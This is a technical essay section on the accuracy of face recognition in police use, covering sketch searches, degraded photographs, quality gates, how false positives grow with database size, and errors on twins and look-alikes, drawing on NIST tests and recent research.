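The best-known conclusion about sketches is that "sketch searches mostly fail", which Garvie quotes from Grother and Ngan's (2014) report for NIST, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms*. Grother and Ngan added photographs of the sketched people to a database of 640,000 mugshots of others and searched it with viewed sketches. The best algorithm left the right person out of the top 50 candidates in 73.3% of searches, and the weakest of the five leading algorithms did so in 81.5%. NIST regarded these figures as probably a best case, because the artist had worked from the photographs.

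Klare, Li and Jain, at Michigan State University, had tried the harder problem in 2011. They used forensic sketches from real crimes whose perpetrators police had later identified, and matched features such as the shape and position of the eyes instead of individual pixels. Klare put the success rate at 45% with a database of more than 10,000 mugshots, significantly better than a leading commercial system. Readers can't compare that rate with NIST's figures without knowing how high in the candidate list the correct mugshot had to appear for a search to count as a success. The sketches may also have been better than average, since a good likeness helps police solve a case.

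Garvie cites a 2013 experiment from the same university that ran forensic sketches and composites through Cognitec's commercial system, with a database of 10,000 images and a candidate list of 200. Slides by Klum, Han and colleagues, from the same laboratory, describe a similar comparison with 100,000 added mugshots, in which commercial systems also did poorly on composites.

These systems are all outdated, and newer networks do much better on at least some drawings. In *CLIP4Sketch*, Jain, Grosz and colleagues (2024) used sketches of 980 people to search a database of 10,000, running AdaFace both in its original form and after further training on sketches. The table compares their results with the older ones. Its fourth column gives how often a randomly picked list of the same length would contain the right person.

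| Test | Sketches | Database and list length | By chance | Right person on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan State, 2013 | Forensic | 10,000; top 200 | 2% | 4.1% |
| Michigan State, 2013 | Composites | 10,000; top 200 | 2% | 6.7% |
| NIST, 2014 | Viewed | 640,000; top 50 | 0.008% | 18.5% to 26.7% |
| Jain and colleagues, 2024, no sketch training | Mostly artistic | 10,000; top 1 | 0.01% | 72% |
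| Jain and colleagues, 2024, with sketch training | Mostly artistic | 10,000; top 1 | 0.01% | 85% |

The commercial system in the 2013 test did only about twice as well on forensic sketches as a random list would have. NIST's algorithms beat chance by a factor of more than 2,000 on viewed sketches, in a far larger database. The comparison isn't clean, because the software and the drawings were different, but it suggests that more accuracy is lost through the witness's memory than through the drawing. Better networks can reduce the loss from matching a drawing to a photograph, but they can't recover facial features that the witness never described.

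### What the newest sketch results measure

The 85% from Jain and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence about police sketches than it looks. Of the 980 people, 796 came from a collection of artistic sketches and only 72 from a set of forensic and "semi-forensic" sketches. Artists drew the semi-forensic ones from memory after seeing a photograph. For these 72 people, 55.8% of same-person pairs matched at an FMR of 0.1% before the extra training and 58.8% after it, a gain of about two people. Repeated runs on three quarters of the training data varied by about 5 points, so the gain could easily be noise.

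The extra training used 245,376 artificial sketches of 27,264 people, which an image generator had made from mugshots. The quality of such sketches matters. AdaFace put the right person first in 72% of searches with no sketch training, but in 14% after Jain and colleagues trained it on sketches from an older kind of generator.

Even the good training made the network worse on the one test set that contained no sketches, where the share of same-person pairs that matched at an FMR of 0.1% fell from 94.1% to 35.1%. Kim and colleagues warn about this loss of earlier abilities. An agency that used such a network would need a separate one for photographs.

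Research from 2026 still mostly uses sketches that are easier to collect than forensic ones. *Bridging Data Trials and Task Barriers* (2026) uses two sets of artists' drawings, with 1,194 and 238 pairs, and 200,000 artificial pairs based on photographs of celebrities. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tests on 994 people from the larger set of drawings, whereas NIST's database in 2014 was more than 600 times that size. *Component-Aware Sketch-to-Image Generation Using Self-Attention Encoding and Coordinate-Preserving Fusion* (2026) turns sketches into photographs and evaluates them with measures of image quality, on which a realistic photograph of the wrong person could score well.

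*SPOT-Face* (2026) reports that in its sketch test, a randomly picked same-person pair outscored a randomly picked different-person pair 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's explanation is that the model was tuned to rank candidates and not to separate scores. Such a model may still produce a helpful list of candidates, but a threshold on its scores would let through many strangers or reject many of the right people.

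*IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to replace the police artist. An image generator produces a photograph-like face from a very poor camera image, a simple sketch and a written description. The system searches a database with that face and shows the witness the closest real person. The witness then marks what to change, and the cycle repeats. In the main experiment, the right person ranked first in 84% of cases on one set of faces and 85% on another.

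In that experiment, however, programs made all the inputs from the target's photograph. They shrank it to 8 by 8 pixels to make the camera image, converted it into a sketch, and described it in words. Another program took the place of the witness. Unlike a real witness, it had a score for how similar the face was to the target's, so it could undo changes that lowered the score. It stopped once two recognition networks had both found the target.

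Further results from Liu and colleagues show that almost all the useful information was in the sketch, the one input that in a real case would have to come through a witness's memory. A standard image generator given only a written description produced faces that led to the right person less than 1% of the time. A model given the description and the tiny camera image did so about 1% of the time. A comparable model given the description and the sketch reached 53% and 44% on the two sets.

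Liu and colleagues also tried the system with volunteers and a database of about 18,200 faces. The volunteers succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts, but they could look at the target's photograph while they worked, so this test didn't measure the effect of memory either. All four failures involved the same two targets, and for each target the search kept returning the same wrong face. In a real investigation, nobody would know that the face was wrong, and a witness who saw it in every round while deciding what to change might come to remember it as the suspect's.

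## Low-quality photographs

Unlike a sketch or an edited image, a poor photograph of the suspect involves no guesses about the face. It can still lead to the wrong person, because the network turns whatever is left of the face into 512 numbers, just as it would with a passport photograph. What is wrong with the image determines how far those numbers are from the ones a clear photograph would have given.

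### What each defect does to a face

The usual measure of a face's resolution is its inter-eye distance, the number of pixels between the eyes. In the 112-by-112 crop that ArcFace-type networks use, alignment puts the eyes about 35 pixels apart. If they are 70 pixels apart in the original, alignment shrinks the face and discards detail. If they are only 12 pixels apart, alignment stretches the face about threefold in each direction, so each original pixel becomes a patch of roughly nine. The crop still has 12,544 pixels but only about 1,400 pixels' worth of information, and any detail that AI sharpening software adds to such a face is invented.

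Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. If a head moves sideways by ten pixels while the shutter is open, each pixel becomes the average of ten adjacent pixels in its row. This smears vertical edges, such as the sides of the nose, but has little effect on horizontal ones, such as the eyebrows.

Compression damages small faces more than large ones. JPEG, a common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores an approximation of each. A face 30 pixels wide is less than four blocks wide, and the edges between the blocks may be sharper than any of the face's features.

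Poor light changes the pixel values of the whole face, and a shadow changes those of part of it. The network learned to ignore some of this variation, but probably not the extremes. A patch of skin that comes out pure white or pure black has lost its detail.

Alignment can rotate a picture, but it can't correct for a head that is turned to the side or bent down. In a side view, half the face is missing, and when somebody looks down at a phone, the forehead takes up much of the crop and the eyes are barely visible. A mask or a pair of sunglasses also hides part of the face, and the network blends the covering into the embedding along with the visible skin.

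Ageing differs from all of these because both photographs can be excellent. The face has changed, so inspecting either photograph alone will not reveal the problem.

### Why misses rise, and when false matches rise too

A simplified calculation shows what happens to the scores. Let $u$ be the embedding that a clear photograph would have given, and $d$ a direction at right angles to it that comes from the defect. Both have length 1. The embedding of the damaged photograph is then

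$$y = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;d$$

where $a$ is 1 for an undamaged image and falls towards 0 as the damage increases. If $d$ has nothing to do with a given clear reference image, it adds nothing to the score on average, and the score shrinks to $a$ times what it was. The right person's score falls towards zero, while strangers' scores were near zero already. At a fixed threshold the system misses more people and, if anything, makes slightly fewer false matches.

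This changes if a stranger's reference image has the same defect. Suppose that the defect pushes every face in the same direction $d$. Two damaged images whose clear versions would have scored $s$ now score

$$a^2 s + (1-a^2)$$

The table uses the average ArcFace scores that Cooper and Farid measured, 0.71 for two photographs of one person and 0.04 for two strangers.

| $a$ | Right person, clear reference image | Stranger, clear reference image | Stranger, reference image with the same defect |
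|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the stranger ranks above the right person. This is the worst case, because real defects shift different faces in only partly similar directions. The same mechanism would explain why NIST saw false positives between people with similar thick-framed glasses. It also makes a blurred probe riskier in a database with many blurred reference images than in one with only clear portraits.

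An agency that lowers the threshold to recover missed matches can cause additional false matches. The lower threshold also applies to clear probes unless the agency sets a separate threshold for each kind of image.

### An experiment with synthetic faces

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) damaged clear images in controlled steps and measured both kinds of error. They used artificial faces so that they could easily rotate thousands of heads by the same amount.

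The researchers generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, an image generator trained on 70,000 Flickr photographs, and used a program called FairFace to label them by sex, race and age. After removing children and images that the pose-editing software could not handle, they had 44,438 faces. From these they drew a reference database of 167, in roughly the racial proportions of the US population, and 167 probes. The database contained the originals of 83 probes but not of the other 84. They ran the experiment 256 times. For recognition they used DeepFace, an open-source package, with the ArcFace network and the threshold that its developers recommend.

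The paper shows its error rates as curves and gives almost no numbers. The table summarises what it reports for each defect.

| Defect | Range | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Horizontal, over 20 to 100 pixels | Rise steeply | Fall as damage increases |
| Low resolution | Shrunk to between 64% and 1% of full size, then enlarged again | Rise steeply | Fall as damage increases |
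| Pose | Five steps in each direction | Rise, sharply in the results by group | Change little, and lower than for other defects |
| Contrast | Pixel values multiplied by 0.25 to 4 | Rise less | Many at low contrast |
| Brightness | 25 to 100 added to each pixel value | Rise less | Many in very bright images |

The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. That ratio makes false positives seem rarer than they would be in a search, because Cuellar and colleagues appear to count each comparison separately. For example, a false positive rate of 0.1% per comparison would produce at least one false positive in about 15% of searches through 167 strangers.

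The results for light are the oddest. The editing program turned each pixel value $f$, which runs from 0 to 255, into

$$g = \min(255,\ \alpha f + \beta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. With $\beta = 100$, every pixel above 155 becomes the same white, and that detail is lost for good. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the picture turns dark and flat, but nearly everything is still there, and multiplying by four would bring most of it back. If low contrast nonetheless causes many false positives, the likely reason is that the network handles dim pictures badly, not that the face is missing. A tester could check this by brightening the same probes and searching again.

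#### Do false positives rise or fall?

The paper is inconsistent about how image degradation affects false positives. Its discussion states that false positives and misses both increase with degradation. But its abstract and results state that false positives peak near the original image quality, and the discussion also states that they are most likely when quality "appears ideal".

The curves, as the results section describes them, mostly support the second claim. False positives peak near the undamaged image and fall on either side, because heavy damage lowers similarity scores for pairs of different people as well as for pairs of the same person. The first claim holds throughout for misses, but for false positives it holds at most for low contrast and high brightness.

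A match from a clear photograph can be more trustworthy than one from a blurred photograph, even when clear photographs cause more false alarms. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated searches at each level of quality. It finds 990 people from clear photographs, with 20 false alarms, and 300 people from blurred ones, with 10 false alarms. The clear photographs cause twice as many false alarms, but only about 2% of their matches are wrong, against about 3% for the blurred ones. An investigator therefore can't use the false positive rate alone to judge how far to trust a match.

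The generator may also contribute to the peak. The team used a setting that moves faces partway towards the generator's average face, which tends to reduce variety. Generated faces of different people may therefore look more alike than those of real strangers, and the resemblance would be clearest in undamaged images.

#### Faces that the detector could not find

Some images were so badly damaged that the detector found no face, but Cuellar and colleagues had the software compute an embedding for them anyway. They argue that this makes their results a cautious estimate, which is true compared with studies that drop such images.

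NIST counts a failure to extract as a miss, so compared with its method, forcing the software to continue can only turn some misses into hits. In a non-mated search, it can only add false positives, since a system that had stopped would have returned nobody. The paper doesn't report how many images the detector failed on, so readers can't correct for either effect. A tester should record these images separately and, if the system in use would have stopped, count them as searches that returned nobody.

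#### Differences between groups

False positives tended to be more common for Black people, particularly Black women, while white men often had the lowest rate. Asian and Black women generally had the highest miss rates. The gaps in misses between groups widened as damage to the photographs increased. The gaps in false positives narrowed, because heavy damage leaves few false positives for any group.

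The experiment can't show how much of these gaps comes from the recognition network and how much from the generator. Only about 5% of the artificial faces were Black. If the generator was trained on few Black faces from Flickr, it may have produced Black faces that resemble one another too closely, and even a network that treated all groups alike would then confuse them more often. The team's 95% intervals don't account for this possibility, because they come from repeated draws from the same artificial population. The analysis also assumes that FairFace labeled every face correctly.

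#### What the artificial faces leave out

In a mated search, the probe was a damaged copy of the reference image. The two images therefore had the same expression, hairstyle, age and camera, which never happens in a police search. (Pose was a partial exception, because the editing software slightly redrew every face, even at zero rotation.) The experiment measures the effect of a defect on an otherwise perfect match. Scores in real searches start lower, so the same blur should push more of them below the threshold.

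The team also tested only one defect at a time, but a single frame from a doorbell camera can have bad light, blur and a steep angle. They list combinations as future work. They did not degrade the reference images either, so the case where both images share a defect remains untested.

Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions, and that it is a useful investigative tool if agencies validate and regulate it. They compare a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition with 0.1% for fingerprints. But the 0.0001% comes from a NIST test of one-to-one comparisons on good images, where NIST by default sets the threshold to produce that rate. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often face recognition gives false positives on blurred stills or in searches.

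### NIST's results by type of image

NIST tests algorithms on real photographs of real people, and on far larger databases. The latest results date from August 2026, when IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it had come first in all the mugshot searches and in searches of border photographs against visa portraits, but gave no error rates. The most useful figures for comparing image types are in *FRVT 1:N Identification*, in which Neurotechnology, another vendor, reports NIST's March 2023 results for its own algorithm and for the best entrant in each test.

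The table gives miss rates (FNIR). In the columns with a threshold, NIST limited false alarms to 0.3% of non-mated searches. In the columns without one, a search counts as a miss if the correct person was not ranked first.

| Probe and reference image | With threshold: Neurotechnology | With threshold: best entrant | No threshold: Neurotechnology | No threshold: best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
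| Mugshot, mugshot | 0.26% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Webcam, mugshot | 1.82% | 0.65% | 0.77% | 0.54% |
| Side view, mugshot | 16.00% | 5.89% | 5.81% | 5.17% |
| Border, visa portrait | 0.72% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| Kiosk, visa portrait | 24.12% | 4.77% | 5.10% | 3.87% |
| Border, border, 10 or more years apart | 6.82% | 1.23% | 1.22% | 0.45% |
| Mugshot, mugshot, 12 or more years apart | 2.86% | 0.20% | 0.39% | 0.23% |

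The database held 3 million images in the last row and 1.6 million in the others. No single algorithm was the best in every row, so the Neurotechnology columns are a better guide to how one algorithm's performance varies between rows. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, on a round from early 2023, lists CloudWalk as the leader on side views, border and kiosk images, SenseTime on webcam images and NEC on old mugshots.

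With a threshold, that algorithm missed 93 times as many people in kiosk photographs as in mugshots. It was a strong entrant, ranking in the top 4% of 341 submissions for frontal and side-view mugshots. Its miss rate was 0.72% for border photographs and 24.12% for kiosk photographs, although NIST searched both sets against the same kind of portrait. The files are also of similar size, mostly 320 by 240 pixels, so a rule that only demanded a minimum file size would have passed both sets. But the kiosk's camera sits above a touchscreen and takes its picture without checking the pose. People look down at the screen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and the frame cuts off part of the face if they are very tall or short.

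The side views were taken in the same sessions as frontal mugshots, with the same camera and lighting, so their 16% miss rate is almost entirely due to angle. The effect of ageing is harder to isolate. Mugshots taken at least 12 years apart had a miss rate of 2.86%, 11 times the ordinary rate, but the database was also larger. Its size explains little of the increase, because the same algorithm missed only 0.65% of ordinary mugshots among 12 million. The border row with the ten-year gap combines the effects of ageing and poor quality in both images.

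Neurotechnology's algorithm ranked the right person first in 94.9% of kiosk searches, but gave that person a score above the threshold in only 75.9%. In at least 19% of searches, therefore, the threshold discarded a correct top-ranked candidate whom a human reviewer could recover.

These figures don't show whether poor images cause more false alarms, because the threshold held false alarms at 0.3%. If strangers' scores rose in the kiosk set, the threshold had to rise too, which would appear in the table as additional misses. An agency with one fixed threshold would instead see additional false alarms. NIST also doesn't explain individual failures, and an earlier NIST report almost entirely excludes the causes of recognition failure, including problems with particular images.

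### The case for newer algorithms

Face recognition now copes with many conditions that once made it fail. The best entrant in 2023 missed one person in 500 when photographs were taken at least 12 years apart, and one in 154 in low-contrast, heavily compressed webcam pictures, with false alarms limited to 0.3%. Miss rates fell quickly. ID Tech reports that in an older round with 75 systems, IDEMIA's algorithm missed 0.35% of people in border photographs. The 2023 leader missed 0.16% at the same false alarm rate and database size. In *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment*, from 2020, Paravision says it cut its miss rates by up to 95% in two years.

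Recognition of faces at difficult angles has also improved. In its summary of NIST's 2024 report, ID Tech reports that SenseTime had a 95% success rate on faces with large changes of pose. IDEMIA Public Security states that its errors on border photographs were more than 40% lower in 2026 than those of its 2025 entry.

Objections to face recognition based on how it handled bad photographs in 2015 therefore apply to software that a careful agency would no longer use. Buyers still need to read vendors' claims closely. ROC (2025), an American company, announced that it was the top "Western vendor" for searches with kiosk and immigration-lane images, a category that excludes CloudWalk and SenseTime, the Chinese companies that led several of the 2023 tests. The leaders' results also don't represent all algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated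 algorithm* reports that in one round of NIST's one-to-one tests, an algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 failed to match 1.08% of same-person pairs of border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million.

The larger gap is that none of NIST's sets in the table contains a frame from a ceiling camera across a car park. Webcam operators, border officers and kiosks all photograph somebody who is standing nearby and knows about the camera. The kiosk results are probably the closest available guide to accuracy for a suspect who never stood in front of the camera, but they are at best an optimistic estimate.

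*GaitFace* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people at long range, tests conditions that those sets don't. At such distances the face covers few pixels, and air turbulence distorts it further. The benchmark compared four recent networks on one-to-one matching, including two versions of AdaFace, which was designed for images of varying quality. It concludes that standard designs are "practically ineffective at this range". EdgeFace, which has 18 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and is meant for portable devices, did better than LV-Face, which has more than 140 million. A buyer therefore can't infer long-range accuracy from a model's size, though the two networks were trained on different photographs, so the result doesn't show that small networks are better at a distance. Results also depended on how many video frames the system used and how it enrolled people, so a test of video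 has to fix both in advance.

### Scoring the quality of an image

An agency can try to catch unsuitable images before it searches with them. Quality software scores each image with a number meant to predict how well recognition will work on it, and a quality gate rejects images below a chosen score.

The main standard for these scores is ISO/IEC 29794-5. ISO, the international standards body, published the first edition in April 2025 (ISO, 2025). That edition is still current but is listed for revision. The standard sets requirements for software that measures how closely a face image conforms to a standard portrait. It covers three uses: collecting photographs for identity documents, enrolling people in a system, and taking probe images for an immediate response, as at a border gate.

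OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality) is the standard's free reference implementation. Biometric Update's *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool* says its purpose is to find images that recognition systems will have difficulty processing. Vendors had long supplied their own quality scores, but one vendor's scores are hard to compare with another's. *Face Image Quality Assessment*, a web page on the OFIQ project, quotes an earlier recommendation for a vendor-independent measure, which might combine properties people can name, such as sharpness, lighting and pose, with features a neural network has learned.

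The standard is poorly suited to police stills. According to ISO, it mainly addresses people who have consented to being photographed or whom an authority may lawfully photograph, and it doesn't cover how to evaluate the quality software. A high score means an image resembles a good portrait. The tester has to find out whether it also predicts correct matches for doorbell footage. Since the software scores one image at a time, it also can't detect how many years separate two photographs.

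#### The curve of error against rejection

The usual check is to sort the test images by quality, discard the worst fraction $r$, and compute the miss rate on the rest at the same threshold. Repeating this for increasing values of $r$ gives a curve of miss rate against $r$. For one-to-one comparisons, the quality of a pair is normally the lower of the two images' quality scores.

Two reference lines help in reading it. If the quality score were worthless, discarding images would be the same as discarding them at random, and the miss rate would stay at its starting value $f$. If the score were perfect, every discarded comparison would be one that was going to fail, and the miss rate would be

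$$E(r) = \frac{f-r}{1-r} \qquad \text{for } r \le f$$

If the miss rate starts at 10%, discarding the worst-scoring 5% would leave it at 10% with a worthless score and reduce it to 5.3% with a perfect one. The closer the real curve is to the perfect one, the better the score predicts misses. The tester would need to draw a second curve to show how discarding affects false matches.

#### What a gate costs

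The curve always shows better performance than users get, because it leaves out the discarded images. In the earlier invented example with blurred stills, the system found the right person in 610 of 1,000 mated searches and raised 25 false alarms in 1,000 non-mated ones. Suppose a gate rejects the worst 30% of probes in each group, including 60 that would have found the right person and 8 that would have caused a false alarm.

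| | No gate | With gate, accepted probes only | With gate, all probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person returned (TPIR) | 61.0% | 78.6% | 55.0% |
| False alarms (FPIR) | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

A vendor could report that the gate raised the hit rate from 61% to almost 79%, but that counts only the images the gate accepted. When rejected images are included, the system identifies 55% of suspects who are in the database, down from 61%. The gate has prevented 8 false alarms and lost 60 correct identifications. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm each false alarm does, but nobody can judge that from the middle column alone. The tester should count each rejected mated probe as a miss and report the share of images rejected, both overall and by group, since a gate that misclassifies dark skin in poor light as underexposure would reject darker-skinned people's photographs more often.

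Rejecting a low-quality photograph does the least harm when somebody can take another. A kiosk could prompt a traveller to look up, and the second photograph would probably match. Police can sometimes go back to the video for a better frame, as the investigators in the Dillon case could have done. If there is no better frame, rejecting the still ends the search.

Refusing low-quality photographs helps more when the search has no threshold, because a reviewer then has to compare a full list of candidates with a face that people also find hard to judge. The false alarm rate doesn't measure this benefit, since every accepted photograph of someone not in the database returns candidates and the rate stays at 100%. It is better to measure how often the right person appears on the list at each level of image quality. If that is close to the rate for a random list, the agency loses almost nothing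 by refusing the image.

Quality checks are easiest to apply to reference images, because the person is usually still present. A check when each photograph was taken could have alerted Police Scotland to its undersized custody photographs in time for officers to retake them.

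## Look-alikes, twins and large databases

Clear photographs can cause false matches too, because some people look very alike. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests with colleagues, attributes most false matches to biological similarity between the two faces, and only some to bad images, such as overexposed ones (Grother, 2021). A quality check can't catch the matches caused by similarity, because even a perfect probe doesn't show whether anyone in the database looks like the person photographed. The chance that someone does grows with the size of the database.

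### How false positives grow with the database

Apple states that Face ID has an FMR of about one in a million. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) quotes this figure along with Apple's warning that the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. One in a million is a very low rate for a phone, which compares a face with its owner's, but a police search compares a face with every reference image in the database.

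In a non-mated search, each comparison has a probability FMR of scoring at or above the threshold, and so a probability of 1 − FMR of scoring below it. If the comparisons are independent and all have the same FMR, the chance that all $N$ strangers score below the threshold is $(1-\text{FMR})^N$. In every other case the search returns at least one wrong person, so

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1-\text{FMR})^N \approx N \times \text{FMR} \quad \text{when } N \times \text{FMR} \text{ is small}$$

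With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and a database of one million people, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 63%. Searches return one stranger on average, but 37% return nobody, 37% return one person and 26% return two or more. With an FMR of one in 100 million and a database of 40 million, FPIR is 33%. Multiplying the FMR by the database size would give 40%, which is too high because a search that returns two strangers is counted twice.

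The table shows what happens to a system with an FMR of one in a million as its database grows, and the FMR it would need to keep FPIR at 1%.

| People in the database | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in a million | FMR needed for an FPIR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% | 1 in 1 billion |

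Reaching a lower FMR means raising the threshold, at the cost of more misses.

Database size also matters when the search has no threshold. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 would score higher than the right person when compared with a blurred still. In a database of 10,000, the right person will usually come first. In a database of 10 million, about 100 strangers will rank above him, and he won't appear on a list of 50. The strangers who do appear will also look more like the suspect than the best candidates from a small database would, because the software has more faces to choose from. This makes the list harder for a reviewer to judge and a later line-up harder for a witness.

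### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every comparison has the same, independent risk of a false match. In practice, the risk is higher between relatives and between people of the same age, sex and ancestry. Some people also have faces that resemble many others.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. The average FMR is again one in a million and the database holds a million people, but one person in ten has a common type of face that matches 9.1 strangers per search on average. The other nine match 0.1 each, so the average is still one false match per search. Almost every search for someone with a common face produces a false positive, compared with only 9.5% of searches for the others. The overall FPIR is about 19%, but the formula gives 63%. It also doesn't show that over half the false positives fall on a tenth of the people.

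Repeated images cause a similar problem. Suppose a database holds a million images of 250,000 people. Comparisons with four photographs of the same stranger aren't independent, since a probe that matches one will probably match the others. Using the number of images in the formula gives an FPIR of 63%, and using the number of people gives 22%. The true figure should lie between the two. A look-alike with twenty mugshots could fill twenty places on a candidate list, unless the software groups images by person.

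Errors in the records can cause correct matches to be counted as false. In a search of 12 million mugshots, Grother found very high scores among pairs that were supposed to show different people. He lists twins, siblings and people on file under two identities as the causes. A tester should therefore check the highest-scoring pairs by hand. Deleting them all as probable record errors would also remove the real look-alikes and make the measured FMR too low.

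Some search algorithms also adjust their scores to the database. One way to do this is to take the strangers who score highest against the probe, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores, and convert each raw score $s$ into

$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a candidate has a raw score of 0.50. In a small database, where the highest-scoring strangers average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the candidate's adjusted score is 4. In a larger database, the highest-scoring strangers might average 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the same candidate would get 3. With a fixed threshold on the adjusted score, false positives therefore grow more slowly than the formula predicts. But the right person's adjusted score also falls, so the system may miss more people. With such software, error rates from one-to-one comparisons predict search errors poorly,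 so the tester has to run actual searches.

### NIST's twins study

Identical twins are the extreme case, because taking photographs more carefully won't make their faces differ more. In an early study, Flynn, Bowyer and colleagues used 126 pairs of identical twins to test three leading algorithms from a 2010 evaluation. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested, for NIST, 478 algorithms that companies and universities had submitted between 2019 and February 2022. They used 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins, from two sources.

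West Virginia University had photographed 546 of the pairs at Twins Days festivals between 2010 and 2018. These were excellent frontal portraits, typically with about 800 pixels between the eyes. The other 152 pairs came from US travel and immigration records, mostly as webcam pictures, typically with about 40 pixels between the eyes. The records showed that the twins in each pair were the same sex, but not whether they were identical.

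NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons between different people in a set of ordinary photographs gave a false match. For the festival portraits, that set consisted of mugshots, and only people of the same sex were compared. The table covers some of the algorithms. The second column gives the miss rate on ordinary mugshots, and the later columns show how often the algorithm treated twins as one person.

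| Algorithm | Misses, ordinary mugshots | Identical twins | Fraternal, same sex | Fraternal, different sex | Immigration twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, 2021 | 0.21% | 99.4% | 79.7% | 1.5% | 85.3% |
| 3DiVi, 2019 | 0.68% | 99.0% | 72.8% | 0% | 74.9% |
| 3DiVi, 2021 | 0.26% | 99.6% | 79.7% | 1.5% | 82.7% |
| Aigen, 2021 | 1.37% | 47.5% | 35.9% | 8.8% | 72.0% |
| Bresee, 2020 | 94.43% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 0% | 1.6% |

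Most algorithms wrongly matched over 99% of pairs of identical twins. Even fraternal twins of the same sex, who are genetically no closer than ordinary siblings, usually matched. Bresee's algorithm did well on twins only because it hardly ever matched any two photographs, even of the same person.

#### Could any algorithm tell identical twins apart?

According to the report's summary, none of the algorithms could distinguish identical twins, but the detailed results are slightly better. Six algorithms that were reasonably accurate on ordinary photographs wrongly matched at most 70% of identical twin pairs as the same person. The best of these, the Aigen algorithm in the table, wrongly matched nearly half.

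Even that success is open to doubt. On the immigration images, the same algorithm matched 72% of twins, not much less than 3DiVi's 2019 entry. It also matched more of the different-sex twins than the Clearview and 3DiVi algorithms in the table, which would be odd if it were good at telling siblings apart. Hanaoka and colleagues mention that some algorithms can't process images as large as the festival portraits. If Aigen's algorithm had trouble with them, it would also have failed to match two portraits of the same twin. The report's tables give miss rates for mugshots and border photographs but not for the festival portraits, so they don't show whether this happened.

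NIST found that face recognition algorithms got no better at telling same-sex twins apart as their general accuracy improved. Between 2019 and 2021, for example, 3DiVi cut its misses on mugshots by more than half, while its false match rate for same-sex fraternal twins rose from 72.8% to 79.7%. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because identical twins score almost as high as two photographs of one person, and a threshold strict enough to separate them would reject too many genuine matches to be usable.

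Identical twins still differ in details such as moles, pores and fine skin texture, but these are visible only at high resolution. A typical festival portrait has 800 pixels between the eyes, but an ArcFace-type network shrinks the face until about 35 are left. NIST suggests that software could use skin texture, and cites an algorithm patented in the 2000s that could tell twins apart this way but needed roughly 120 pixels between the eyes. About 95% of the study's immigration photographs fell short of that, as would most stills from security cameras.

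The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The festival images that NIST compared were taken on the same day, so both twins were photographed in the same lighting and at exactly the same age, and people who attend a twins festival may look more alike than other twins. The rates for different-sex twins rise in steps of about 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that they are based on only about 136 comparisons. Because 85% of the festival participants were white, the study couldn't compare ethnic groups.

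#### What has changed since 2022

NIST still runs a benchmark for twins, which Grother lists in his slides from June 2026. He claims there that a good modern algorithm will find a person if the photographs are good and recent enough, but he names twins among the exceptions. His slides on twins give no new false match rates. The 2022 figures are evidence that the problem was nearly universal then, but we can't tell from them how the best algorithms of 2026 perform.

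According to the slides, about 0.7% of people in the US are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins. Of the fraternal twins, 58% have a twin of the same sex. Counting both kinds, about one person in 48 has a same-sex twin.

By a rough estimate, twins alone could account for more than half of the false positives allowed in the NIST searches described earlier. Suppose that a database contains a random tenth of the population and that Clearview's rates from the table apply. If a person who isn't in the database has an identical twin, the chance that the twin is in it and matches is 10% × 99.4%. For a same-sex fraternal twin, it is 10% × 79.7%. Weighted by how common such twins are, this comes to about 0.18% of non-mated searches, compared with the 0.3% in which the NIST searches allowed false positives. A search would normally use a stricter threshold than the twins study did, which should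 reduce false positives from fraternal twins but probably wouldn't reduce those from identical twins by much.

### Siblings and unrelated look-alikes

Siblings who are not twins can be a problem for search even when their scores are low. *State of the Art in Biometrics* (Grother, Ngan and Watson) describes a search with a photograph of Mei Ngan's sister in a database that contained Ngan's picture and 12 million mugshots. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, all with low scores. A score threshold would probably have removed her from the results, but without one, an investigator would have looked at her first.

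Face recognition can also confuse unrelated people. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks after a face recognition search had wrongly led to him. Parks's photograph was later among 12 million in a test that Grother describes. Grother's slide appears to show that, when given the real suspect's photograph, five algorithms ranked Parks first and another ranked him eighth, all with weak scores. Several algorithms thus seem to have made the same mistake, so checking a match with another vendor's software may not expose a look-alike. But this is one case, which became known because it went wrong, so it can't show how often algorithms agree on the wrong person.

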